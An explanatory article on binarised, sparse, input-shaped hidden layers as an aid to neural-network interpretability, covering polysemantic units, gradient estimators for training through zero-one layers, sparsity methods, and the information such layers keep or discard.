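# Binarised intermediate layers and the interpretability of neural networks

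## What is a binarised, input-shaped layer, and why might it be easier to understand?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an answer through a chain of layers. An image, a recording or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored coefficients, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negatives with zero, and passes the results on. The layers between the input and the answer are called hidden layers. Each consists of units, or neurons, and the number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the answers come out right, but nobody decides what a given hidden unit should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

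A binarised layer is a hidden layer whose activations can only be 0 or 1. It can also be sparse, meaning that few of its units are on for any one input, and input-shaped, meaning that it has one position for every pixel or word. A person could look at a layer with all three properties much like a photograph with a few circles drawn on it, or a page with some words underlined. It is reasonable to hope that this makes the network's information easier to map at that layer, but the hope combines several ideas, and the evidence for them is uneven.

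### The trouble with ordinary units

The obvious way to study a hidden layer is to find out which inputs make each unit fire. This often works, but it fails for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the unit as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no hidden trait in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Dreyer and colleagues, in which a unit in another classifier, ResNet50, fired for both lipstick and wild boars. The idea that a unit may serve several features is old; *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces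 it to Hinton in 1981.

Such units make the connections between layers hard to interpret too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Whether a unit responds to several things or one broad thing is partly a matter of judgement. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic units, such as one that fires for dice and poetry, from faceted units, such as a cutlery unit whose three facets are knives, forks and spoons, but describes the distinction as subjective.

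A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units. Superposition cannot explain every case, because *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic units also occur in models with spare capacity. Whatever the cause, restricting activations to 0 and 1 does not remove it. A binary unit that outputs 1 for both cat faces and car fronts is as polysemantic as before, and arguably harder to interpret, because its output no longer shows any difference in strength between the two responses.

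### Three constraints

It helps to write the network as

x → g → m → h → y

where x is the input, m is the binarised layer, g is everything before it, h is everything after it, and y is the answer. Both g and h may be large, ordinary networks with real-valued weights. The notation follows Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *Sparling*, whose simplest task shows what m might look like. The input is a noisy image of 100 × 100 pixels with three to six different digits scattered around a rough circle, and the answer is the digits in anticlockwise order, starting from the smallest. The ideal m has a position for every pixel and ten channels, one per digit, so that m[i, j, c] = 1 if digit c occurs at position (i, j) and 0 otherwise. That makes 100,000 entries, of which 4.5 on average are ones. The density, meaning the fraction of non-zero entries, is 0.000045.

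This ideal layer obeys three separate constraints, and each has its own rationale.

Restricting a unit to 0 or 1 removes the need to explain how strongly it fires. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that when a feature can fire weakly or strongly, it isn't enough to show that it fires exactly when some concept is present. One must also explain why it fired as strongly as it did, or show that the strength makes no difference. They took small language models trained on Python code and cut each one down to the few parts it needed for a simple task, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. When they then forced every remaining part to take one of two values, the models could still do many of the tasks.

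Some parts did not fit into two values, though, even when their meaning was clear. One took three distinct values, for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. A binary layer needs two units to represent this distinction ("at least one deep" and "at least two deep"). Binarising can therefore replace gradations in one unit's strength with a pattern over several units, which then needs explaining. It also leaves unexplained why the threshold between off and on lies where it does. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports mixed results in language models with features that were both binary and sparse.

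In a sparse layer, few units are active for any given input, so there is less to explain. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a parent with 10,000 children asking who broke a window. The answer is useful if one child raises a hand, but not if they all do, some higher than others. The experiment used 1,000 charts and graphs to compare two ways of describing an image with 128 small visual patterns. In an ordinary convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds its input, all 128 filters responded to a chosen patch. Under sparse coding, which penalises activity and makes the patterns compete, only 5 did. The difference is partly built in, because only sparse coding pushed activations towards zero, but it shows how few active patterns can be left to explain. Those 5 activations were still real numbers, so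 the experiment is evidence about sparsity and doesn't test binarising.

When a layer is shaped like the input, each 1 in it corresponds to a place in the input, such as the third word or an area near the top left corner, whereas a 1 in an ordinary hidden layer is identified only by a unit number, such as "unit 2,317". The match may be coarse. Kim and colleagues' layer had 32 × 32 positions for an image of 128 × 128 pixels, or one for every four pixels in each direction.

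### Masks and concept maps

Two quite different kinds of layer fit this description, and interpretability papers use both. Here is a 5 × 5 image in which each number gives a pixel's brightness from 0 to 9. It contains a vertical stroke, a horizontal stroke and a speck of dirt, and the task is to name the strokes from top to bottom.

```
image          mask           map: vertical  map: horizontal
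0 7 0 0 3      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 8 0 0 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 7 0 0 0      0 1 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 9 9 8      0 0 1 1 1      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 1 0
```

The mask has one channel, which selects which pixels to keep. The network multiplies the mask with the image, so h receives the six brightness values 7, 8, 7, 9, 9 and 8 in their original positions, without the speck. The concept map has one channel for each kind of thing, and h receives only the map, which here has one mark for "vertical stroke here" and one for "horizontal stroke here". The answer is h(x ⊙ m) with a mask and h(m) with a concept map, where ⊙ means multiplication position by position.

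This difference affects how much of the network a person can understand. The mask shows where the relevant pixels are, but h still has to recognise strokes in those pixels by some opaque process. With the concept map, g has already recognised the strokes, and h only has to read two marks in order.

*Hide-and-Seek* (Tagaris and Stafylopatis, 2020) defines an input mask as a binary array of the input's shape that hides part of the input. It defines a model's interpretability as the share of the input that is hidden. The mask above would score 19/25, or 76%. This score measures how little of the input is visible, so a mask that showed a single pixel would score 96%, even if no person could see why that pixel should determine the answer. A mask's pattern can also leak the answer to h, which would make the visible pixels a poor guide to what h used.

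### Binarised for whom?

Much of the literature on binary networks has a purpose other than interpretability. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) defines a binarised neural network as one whose weights and hidden activations are all −1 or +1, a design that suits small embedded devices. This design doesn't keep most units inactive or arrange them like the input, so a fully binary network can be just as hard to interpret as a real-valued one. A network can also have real-valued weights throughout and binarise the activations of a single layer to make it easier to interpret.

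In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, Wu, Lin and Tang (2015) wanted to cut activation memory by a factor of 32, and they also argued that binary activations give "a clear definition of neuron firing". (Binarising the weights was a separate step. Setting most of them to −1 or +1 as well lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 73.08% to 63.55%.) *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a unit with a threshold works like a branch in a decision tree, and so may be easier to interpret than a unit with a graded output.

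Wu and colleagues then binarised a late layer of 4,096 units in an image classifier and measured how often images from each of 1,000 classes switched each unit on. Some units split the classes along familiar lines, such as animals against artefacts, or dogs against birds, fish and reptiles. Other units split them in ways that made no obvious sense. To find which parts of an image mattered, the researchers removed pieces one by one until the unit flipped, which is a clear-cut test only when a unit has two states. One unit responded to wing-like shapes on butterflies, geese, sailboats and mountains.

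This is a fair test of binarity by itself, because the layer lacked the other two properties. Its activations were 58% zeros and 42% ones, so it was not sparse, and it had no spatial layout. The result is modest. Each unit was clearly on or off, but not all units had a clear meaning, and the researchers wrote the descriptions of the units themselves.

### Four claims to test

"Easier to understand" is too vague to be right or wrong. It divides into four claims that an experiment could refute.

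*A person can read the layer by eye.* Someone who sees only m should be able to tell what g has detected, and ideally to predict y. The proper test uses people who did not build the network and do not know the answer.

*The information it carries has a calculable limit.* If every 5 × 5 image yields exactly two marks in the two-channel map, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible maps, so h receives at most about 10.3 bits. The mask with six ones has 177,100 possible patterns, or 17.4 bits, but counting only the zeros and ones understates the information a mask lets through, because it also passes on six brightness values, which bring the total to about 37 bits.

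*Each mark depends on the input beneath it.* An input-shaped layer does not guarantee this, because a deep g can combine pixels from the whole image before it places a mark in a corner. Gupta and colleagues build this property into g. In the digit task, each entry of m depends only on a window of 17 × 17 pixels. As a result, if a region contains no marks, changing its pixels cannot alter the answer unless the change produces a mark there or nearby, whatever the rest of the image contains. Methods that score the importance of pixels for a single image cannot guarantee this.

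*Changing a mark changes the output as expected.* In their version of this test, Gupta and colleagues took 1,000 inputs that the network had answered correctly, changed all the marks of one kind into another, and checked whether the new answer was exactly the one the change implied. It was in 99.3% of cases for images of digits, 93.4% for recordings of spoken digits and 86.1% for images of formulas to be transcribed into LaTeX. They suspect the rate was lower for formulas because several channels could stand for the same character, in large and small forms, and the edit sometimes used the wrong one. These results are good, but the marks in this layer still had strengths.

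A layer can pass some of these tests and still mislead, because it can look like the input without meaning what the input means at that position. Suppose that the strokes in the 5 × 5 images always have their centres in even-numbered columns. Then g could use one channel for both kinds of stroke, placing the mark on the centre of a vertical stroke and one pixel to the left of the centre of a horizontal one. h would treat a mark in an even column as vertical and a mark in an odd column as horizontal. The network would always answer correctly, and every mark would sit on a stroke and depend only on the pixels around it, but a person looking at the layer would wrongly conclude that the network had lost the difference between the two kinds. Gupta and colleagues foresee this problem, and their theory has to assume that the positions of marks are irregular enough to prevent it. An editing test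 could expose it, because moving a mark by one pixel would unexpectedly turn a horizontal stroke into a vertical one for h.

The studies so far cover the three constraints in different combinations.

| Work | Binary | Sparse | Input-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | yes | no, 42% ones | no |
| Kim and colleagues | no | yes, about 4% active | yes, on a coarser grid |
| Tagaris and Stafylopatis | yes | yes, training rewards hidden pixels | yes, but as a mask |
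| Gupta and colleagues | in the theorem only | yes, extremely | yes |

*Sparling* comes closest to the full idea. Its theorem concerns a binary map, but in the layer that Gupta and colleagues trained, each mark has a strength. They found that about 4 bits per mark, or 16 levels, were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. The masks in *Hide-and-Seek* nominally meet all three constraints, but h still receives real-valued pixels through them. No study appears to have trained a binary, sparse, input-shaped concept map, made the answer depend on that map alone, and then lifted each constraint in turn to see which of the four claims fails. Success with a sparse spatial layer that has graded marks is therefore evidence for sparsity and layout, but it doesn't show whether restricting the marks to zeros and ones would have helped.

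## How can a network be trained through a layer of zeros and ones?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error as a single number, the loss. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. To get the gradient for an early weight, it multiplies the slopes of all the operations between that weight and the loss. If one of those operations is a binarised layer, its slope is zero, so the gradient is zero too.

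Take a unit with a single input, x = 2. The unit multiplies x by its weight w and adds a constant, which gives a pre-activation a = 0.3. It outputs m = 1 if a ≥ 0 and m = 0 otherwise, so here it outputs 1. Suppose the incoming gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to m, is −0.8, meaning that a larger m would lower the loss. The gradient for the weight is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂m × ∂m/∂a × x = −0.8 × 0 × 2 = 0

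The middle factor is zero because a tiny change in a leaves the output at 1. The slope is also zero at every other value of a except the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. The gradient of every earlier weight in g, the part of the network before the binarised layer, is multiplied by this zero, so it is zero too. Training could still adjust h, the part after the layer, but g would keep its random starting weights, so its marks would mean nothing.

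### Substituting a slope

The simplest remedy is to replace the step's zero slope with a nonzero one in the backward pass. The forward pass still uses the hard step, so h receives only zeros and ones. Hinton proposed this in a 2012 lecture, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013).

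The identity version sets the slope to 1, which makes the weight gradient −0.8 × 1 × 2 = −1.6. The sigmoid version uses the slope of the smooth S-shaped curve σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and that slope is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)). At a = 0.3, σ(a) is about 0.574 and the slope is about 0.244, so the weight gradient is −0.8 × 0.244 × 2 ≈ −0.39. Papers often don't make clear which version they use. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name covers both a crude constant slope and an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of random units.

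Both versions raise w, which pushes a further above the threshold even though the output is already 1, its maximum. This update helps only if it also lifts other, similar inputs over the threshold.

The estimated gradient can also have the wrong sign. Bengio and colleagues state that the sign is right when there is only one layer of such units. That is true if the loss rises or falls steadily between m = 0 and m = 1, but suppose the loss is (m − 0.6)². An output of 1 gives a loss of 0.16 and an output of 0 gives a loss of 0.36, so the unit should stay on. Yet the slope at m = 1 is +0.8, which pushes the unit off, and the slope at m = 0 is −1.2, which pushes it back on. The unit flips back and forth around its threshold because the updates push its output towards 0.6, a value it can't produce.

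Another variant uses a slope of 1 in a window around the threshold and 0 outside it. Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsity-Inducing Binarized Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with 0/1 activations and binary weights this way, and learned both the threshold θ and the window's size Δ during training. The window ran from θ − ρΔ to θ + Δ, so a small ρ left little room below the threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was 49.4% with ρ = 1, 50.5% with ρ = 0.3 and 41.9% with ρ = 0.1. A likely reason for the drop is that a unit that is off needs some gradient to switch on.

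### Random units

A different approach makes the unit's output random. A stochastic binary unit outputs 1 with probability p = σ(a) and 0 otherwise. Its output still jumps, but its average loss, p·L(1) + (1 − p)·L(0), changes smoothly with a. For the weight, the exact gradient of that average is

p(1 − p) × (L(1) − L(0)) × x

This is easy to calculate with one unit, but with n units the program would have to run h on all 2ⁿ patterns of zeros and ones.

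The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs only one run. It draws m at random, measures the loss L, and estimates the gradient as (m − p) × L × x. Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws equals the exact gradient. It doesn't need the slope of h. But individual estimates can vary widely around that average. Subtracting a constant called a baseline from L reduces this variance and leaves the average unchanged. The best baseline is an average of the loss weighted by (m − p)².

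To compare the estimators, suppose the loss in the example is 0.4(m − 2)². Its slope at m = 1 is −0.8, as before, and the exact gradient is −0.587.

| Estimator | Gradient if m = 1 | Gradient if m = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through, sigmoid | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.56 |
| Straight-through, identity | −1.60 | −3.20 | −2.28 |
| REINFORCE | +0.34 | −1.84 | −0.59 |
| REINFORCE with the best baseline | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |

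Plain REINFORCE gives the correct gradient on average, but more than half the time (whenever m = 1) it pushes the weight in the wrong direction. The baseline fixes this completely in this example only because there is a single unit. In a layer with thousands of random units, L also depends on the other units' outputs, and a constant baseline cannot remove that noise. In experiments by Bengio and colleagues, units trained with REINFORCE needed a learning rate (the size of each step) 100 times smaller than the rest of the network.

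The sigmoid version's small error comes from how the straight-through estimator approximates the change in loss from m = 0 to m = 1. The exact gradient depends on the actual change, −1.2, while the estimator uses the slope at one end, either −0.8 or −1.6. This would be exact if the loss were a straight line. Wang and Bui (2026) explain in *Beyond ReinMax* that a newer estimator, ReinMax, in effect averages the slopes at the two ends, like the trapezium rule for the area under a curve, which gives exactly −1.2 in this example. However, ReinMax's estimates vary more. In a small test network, their standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

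### Softening the step

Slope annealing replaces σ(a) with σ(s·a) and raises s from 1 during training, so that a gentle curve slowly becomes a step. For the example unit, the slope is 0.24 at s = 1, 0.75 at s = 5 and 0.05 at s = 20. As the curve steepens, the substitute slope gets closer to that of the real step, but units away from the threshold stop receiving a useful gradient. If s rises too fast, these units stop changing before they have learned anything.

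Tagaris and Stafylopatis pass hard zeros and ones forward and use the steepening sigmoid only for gradients. *DEPAS* (2023), which generates images of tissue samples by first producing a map of tissue and air, instead passes the sigmoid's soft values forward during training. Its steepening sigmoid worked better on high-resolution images than the other approaches tried.

The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, also called the Concrete distribution, combines softening with randomness. For a single on/off unit, the program draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

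c = σ((a + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)

where the temperature τ controls how soft the result is. Take a = 0.3 again. If u = 0.6, then c is 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.999 at τ = 0.1. If u = 0.2, it is 0.25 at τ = 1 and about 0.00002 at τ = 0.1. At any temperature, c exceeds one half with probability σ(0.3) = 0.574, just like the random binary unit. But c is a smooth function of a once u is fixed, so ordinary gradients can pass through it.

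Lower temperatures bring c closer to a true binary output and reduce the bias, but Wang and Bui point out that they also raise the variance. Training can therefore start at a high temperature and lower it over time. Another option is to use the hard value in the forward pass and the gradient of c in the backward pass. *Pixel-wise Attentional Gating for Parsimonious Pixel Labeling* (2018), which uses a 0/1 mask over pixels to save computation, reports that this did slightly better than using c in both passes, despite the mismatch between the hard value and the gradient.

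The related Hard Concrete distribution stretches the range of c slightly beyond 0 and 1, then clips c back to between 0 and 1. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) explains that exact zeros and ones then occur with non-zero probability, though values in between remain possible.

### Keeping the ones rare

None of these methods makes a layer sparse. The most direct way to do that is to add a penalty λ to the loss for every 1. In the example, this changes the incoming gradient from −0.8 to −0.8 + λ. With λ = 0.5 the gradient is −0.3 and training still pushes the unit on, but with λ = 1 it is +0.2 and training pushes the unit off. A unit therefore tends to stay on only if that appears to lower the loss by more than λ. The right value of λ is hard to guess in advance.

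A penalty can also push units towards a chosen density. Bengio and colleagues wanted each of 2,000 units to be on 10% of the time, so they penalised any unit whose average activation differed from 0.1. They noticed that a unit could avoid the penalty by staying near 0.1 on every input instead of being clearly on for a tenth of them. For some types of unit, they added noise to discourage this. For others, they adjusted the penalty's weight λ automatically, raising it when density went above 11% and lowering it when density went below 9%.

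A fixed top-k rule avoids the penalty. It sets the k largest pre-activations to 1 and the rest to 0, so the density of a layer with n entries is exactly k/n. This suits tasks where every input contains the same number of things. The digit images in *Sparling* contain three to six digits, so a top-4 rule would miss two digits in some images and add a false mark in others.

A threshold set from a quantile is more flexible, because it fixes the density over a batch of inputs rather than for each one. In the digit task, a batch of 32 images has 3.2 million entries, and at the ideal density the threshold would keep the 144 largest, however they are spread among the images. After training, the threshold has to become a constant, or an image's marks would depend on the other images in its batch. Bengio and colleagues similarly had to adjust their threshold at test time, choosing one that gave 10%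 ones because cutting their units' probabilities at 0.5 gave the wrong proportion.

Datta, Liu and Beerel (2024), in *Can We Get the Best of Both*, derive a threshold from a layer's activations. They scale and clip the values to between 0 and 1, then divide the sum of their squares by their sum. For the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.86/1.2 ≈ 0.72, so only the last becomes 1. An extra term in the loss pushes values away from the threshold, which makes accidental flips less likely. A VGG16 image classifier whose activations were 76% zeros reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 70.1% without binarising. At the same sparsity, a ResNet50 fell from 73.1% to 67.0%. These networks binarise activations throughout to save energy, so their accuracy may drop more than it would with one binarised layer. However, a layer with 24% ones is more than 5,000 times as dense as the ideal digit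 map.

Very low densities also make training difficult. Datta and colleagues point out that the gradient for a weight leading out of a unit is multiplied by the unit's output, so the weight doesn't change when the output is 0. When nearly every unit is off, h hardly learns, and without a competent h, the gradients that reach g give it little information about where the marks should go. This is a good reason to start with a high density and lower it gradually, as the adaptive algorithm behind *Sparling* does.

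Tagaris and Stafylopatis also tighten their mask gradually. Their loss is α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (number of ones in the mask). α starts at 1, so at first the loss depends only on classification. The program keeps the last 100 classification losses and lowers α slightly when all of them are within about 10% of their average. The network then masks more pixels, which makes the task harder and the loss fluctuate for a while. When the loss settles, the program lowers α again. With a fixed α, some networks with a hard threshold got stuck hiding the same pixels in every image. The researchers saw no such case with the adaptive rule, and training was also faster.

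### Which estimator works best?

Early comparisons of these methods gave conflicting results. Bengio and colleagues used their sparse units to switch parts of a network on and off while it classified MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The straight-through estimator gave a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for REINFORCE, and its identity version did better than its sigmoid version. Two years later, *MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator that clearly outperformed the straight-through estimator on some tasks.

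The 2020 comparison by Tagaris and Stafylopatis is closer to the subject here because it trained binary masks over images. They ran each estimator ten times on CIFAR-10 and counted a run as a success if the network hid at least 90% of the pixels and kept at least 90% of an ordinary classifier's accuracy. The sigmoid version succeeded in 4 runs, slope annealing in 2, the identity version in 1 and REINFORCE in none. With only ten runs each, a gap of 4 to 1 or wider would turn up about three times in ten even if the sigmoid and identity versions were equally good. The results for slope annealing are also not quite consistent, because the paper's best CIFAR-10 network used a rate of increase at which no run succeeds elsewhere in the paper.

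A single successful mask is weak evidence that a method produces them reliably. Even with the adaptive rule, some runs collapsed, masking almost everything or almost nothing. With a hard threshold, 3 of the 10 runs collapsed: one kept less than 20% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy, and two hid less than 20% of the pixels. With random units, 2 collapsed, both by hiding too little. Among the remaining runs, hard thresholds hid more pixels on average (80% against 65%), while random units kept slightly more of the ordinary classifier's accuracy (88% against 86%).

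Results from 2026 favour methods that use more information about the unit than the identity version does. Dou, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks*, simulated networks with a hidden layer of 400 random 0/1 units and trained them on MNIST. Accuracy levelled off near 93% with the identity version and reached about 98% with a slope estimated from the units' own samples using the sigmoid formula. The estimated slope is zero with one sample, so this method needs at least two samples of each unit per input. The next layer receives their average, which can be ½ with two samples, so the layer isn't quite binary. All versions also used the same learning rate, which may have suited the identity version badly because its gradients are at least four times as large as the sigmoid version's.

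Wang and Bui compared seven estimators on networks that compress and rebuild MNIST images through units that each choose one of several options. The plain straight-through estimator, using the softmax counterpart of the sigmoid slope, had the worst loss in all six layouts. With 30 units of ten options each, its test loss was 136.5, against 101.7 for the Gumbel-softmax version and 100.8 for ReinMax. On/off units may behave differently.

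The identity version has some theoretical support. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, training a two-layer network with binary activations this way amounts to ordinary gradient descent on a different, well-behaved loss. The excess error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. This is reassuring for small networks but doesn't settle which version to use for deep ones.

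On present evidence, the sigmoid version is a sensible starting point, and the Gumbel-softmax with a hard forward pass is worth trying next. But the 2013 result may still matter for very sparse layers. A unit that fires with probability 0.01 has a sigmoid slope of about 0.01, so the sigmoid version barely updates it, while the identity version updates it as much as any other unit. None of these comparisons used a sparse concept map or checked whether a better estimator produces marks that people find easier to understand.

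### Soft in training, hard in use

Many methods apply the hard step only after training. *Learning Physically Meaningful and Actionable Key Geometries via Multimodal Information Bottlenecks* (2026) trains a mask over parts of molecules and surfaces with a relaxed layer, lowers the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1, and thresholds the values at 0.5 only when the finished model is used. A person therefore inspects a different layer from the one h was trained on.

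The difference can be large, because soft values carry information that rounding removes. Suppose a single soft unit outputs 0.05 for the digit 0, 0.15 for the digit 1, and so on up to 0.95 for the digit 9. h can identify all ten digits from that number. After rounding at 0.5, h can determine only whether the digit is below 5. A person who saw the rounded layer would also misunderstand how the soft network worked.

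Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this kind of loss in networks where every unit chooses one of 16 logic gates, such as AND or OR. During training, each unit used a weighted blend of all 16. Replacing each blend with its most heavily weighted gate lowered accuracy by about 3%. Adding Gumbel noise and forcing a hard choice in the forward pass reduced this drop by 98%. When they added the noise but kept the blend, accuracy rose slightly faster during training but the drop was larger. Both the choice of gate and the signals between gates were soft, so the 3% isn't an estimate for a single binarised layer.

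Closing the gap also doesn't guarantee a good hard network. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that even when the soft and hard versions perform equally well, another set of hard choices may be better than the one produced by rounding. *Sparse Interventions* limits how many mask values may lie strictly between 0 and 1 during training. This keeps the two versions similar, but the limit has to be tight because even a few intermediate values can carry a lot of information.

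Values between zero and one can distort an explanation, as they do in some concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of human-labelled concepts and then answer from that list. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained such models on two yes/no concepts, where the correct answer was "yes" if either concept was present. When a model used soft concept values, between zero and one, and learned the concepts and the answer together, its value for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. When the training put little weight on the concept labels, the first concept's values resembled the answer more than the concept.

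*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test, which makes the concept labels meaningless by shuffling them and then retrains the network. The accuracy of one design with hard concepts fell to about chance (10% on CIFAR-10), as it should if its answers depend on what the concepts mean. Another design, with continuous concept values, stayed almost as accurate as before.

The hard models of Parisini and colleagues did well partly because of their hard values and partly because they learned their concepts separately from the answer, so training did not reward them for encoding the answer in the concepts. A binarised layer trained through a straight-through estimator lacks this protection, because the gradient from the answer reaches g and can shape the pattern of zeros and ones. However, because the forward pass is hard, h still receives only the zeros and ones that a person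 can see from the layer.

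## How much information can the layer carry, and what does binarising discard?

Because h receives only zeros and ones, the most that a binarised layer can pass on is easy to calculate. A layer that can show N different patterns carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Each extra unit doubles the number of patterns, so n units with no limit on sparsity carry up to n bits. If exactly k units must be on, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose k units from n,

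C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

and the capacity is log₂ C(n, k) bits. A one-channel layer of 28 × 28 positions, the size of an MNIST image, has n = 784.

| Ones in the layer | Possible patterns | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 10²³⁶ | 784 |
| 392 | about 3 × 10²³⁴ | 779 |
| 20 | about 2.5 × 10³⁹ | 131 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 784 | 9.6 |

Sparsity sharply reduces the total information the layer can carry, but each remaining 1 carries more. Each 1 carries about 2 bits when the layer has 392 ones and about 6.5 bits when it has 20.

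Naming one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the position of a single 1 in the layer can carry almost three times that much. If g is deep enough to recognise the digit by itself, it can put the 1 in the first row for the digit 0, in the second row for the digit 1, and so on, so that h only has to convert the row number into the answer. The layer would be 99.9% zeros and would show nothing about how the network recognised the digit. Sparsity alone could rule this out only if it left the layer with fewer possible patterns than there are answers, and two 1s already give enough patterns for a thousand classes.

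The same is true of much sparser layers if they are large. The ideal map for the scattered-digit task of Gupta and colleagues has 100,000 entries. The positions of four marks in it can carry 61.9 bits, while an answer made of four different digits, the first of which is the smallest, has 1,260 possible values and needs only 10.3 bits. If each mark also has one of 16 strengths, which was enough for that task, the strengths add another 16 bits. Binarising the marks would therefore remove about a fifth of the capacity.

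These figures are upper limits. A trained layer may use only a small share of its possible patterns, so how much information it carries has to be measured experimentally.

### Three kinds of loss

Binarising always discards magnitude, which is how strongly each unit fired. It may also discard fine detail (facts about the input that one could otherwise infer from the layer), information that the task needs, or both.

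Suppose the input is one pixel with a whole-number brightness from 0 to 9. A single binary unit that turns on at a brightness of 5 or more loses most of the detail. Nine binary units with thresholds from 1 to 9 lose none, because the number of units that are on equals the brightness. If the task is only to decide whether the brightness is at least 5, the single unit keeps all the information needed.

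Binarising can discard different kinds of information, so an experiment that measures one kind of loss gives little evidence about the others. Training a classifier on binarised activations tests whether they keep what the task needs, while reconstructing the input from them tests how much detail about the input they keep.

### What survives in an image classifier

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, ran the first kind of test on AlexNet. This image classifier has five convolutional layers that keep a coarse spatial layout, followed by fully connected layers that lose it. They set every positive activation to 1 and the rest to 0, then trained a linear classifier on these binary values to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. The scores are mean average precision, which is 100 when, for each kind of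 object, the classifier ranks every image that contains it above every image that doesn't.

| Layer | Non-zero activations | Score with magnitudes | Score after binarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| CONV2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| CONV3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| CONV4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| CONV5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| FC6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| FC7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

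Agrawal and colleagues' description of the drop as negligible fits FC6 and FC7, but not the convolutional layers, which are shaped like the input and lost between 2.3 and 7.4 points. CONV1 lost the most, perhaps because nearly all its units were on, so setting them to 1 left an almost uniform pattern. That imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because nearly as large a share of FC6's units were off, and FC6 lost almost nothing.

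They also kept the magnitudes in CONV5 and removed the locations, by taking only the largest value in each channel. This lowered the classification score from 65.6 to 62.5, a smaller drop than binarising caused. When the task was to find objects and draw boxes around them, the score fell from 47.6 to 25.4 without locations, but only to 45.7 without magnitudes. The information a layer needs to keep therefore depends on the task, and an input-shaped layer is useful mainly when position is part of the answer.

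Information that survives binarising may still be hard for a person to read. In a separate test that kept the magnitudes, Agrawal and colleagues ranked the 256 channels of CONV5 by their usefulness for each kind of object. For people, one channel gave half of the full score and 15 gave 90%, but reaching 90% for cows and sofas took 100. For most objects, a person would have to consider dozens of channels together.

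### Rebuilding the image from the pattern

To test how much detail is lost at each layer of AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Convolutional Networks with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network per layer to reconstruct the image from the activations. They measured error as a percentage of the average distance between two test images, so 100% is no better than picking another test image at random. Before any binarising, this method's errors were 35% from CONV5, 51% from FC6, 56% from FC7 and 58% from FC8, according to a comparison in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). The images reconstructed from the later layers were blurred but kept the colours and rough positions of objects.

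To binarise a layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox kept the sign of each activation and gave all the non-zero ones the same absolute value. In every layer except FC8 the activations cannot be negative, so only the pattern of zeros and non-zeros remained. They plotted the resulting errors but did not list the values. Binarising hardly changed the reconstruction from FC7, and especially from FC6, and they conclude that the pattern in FC6 contains virtually all the information about the image.

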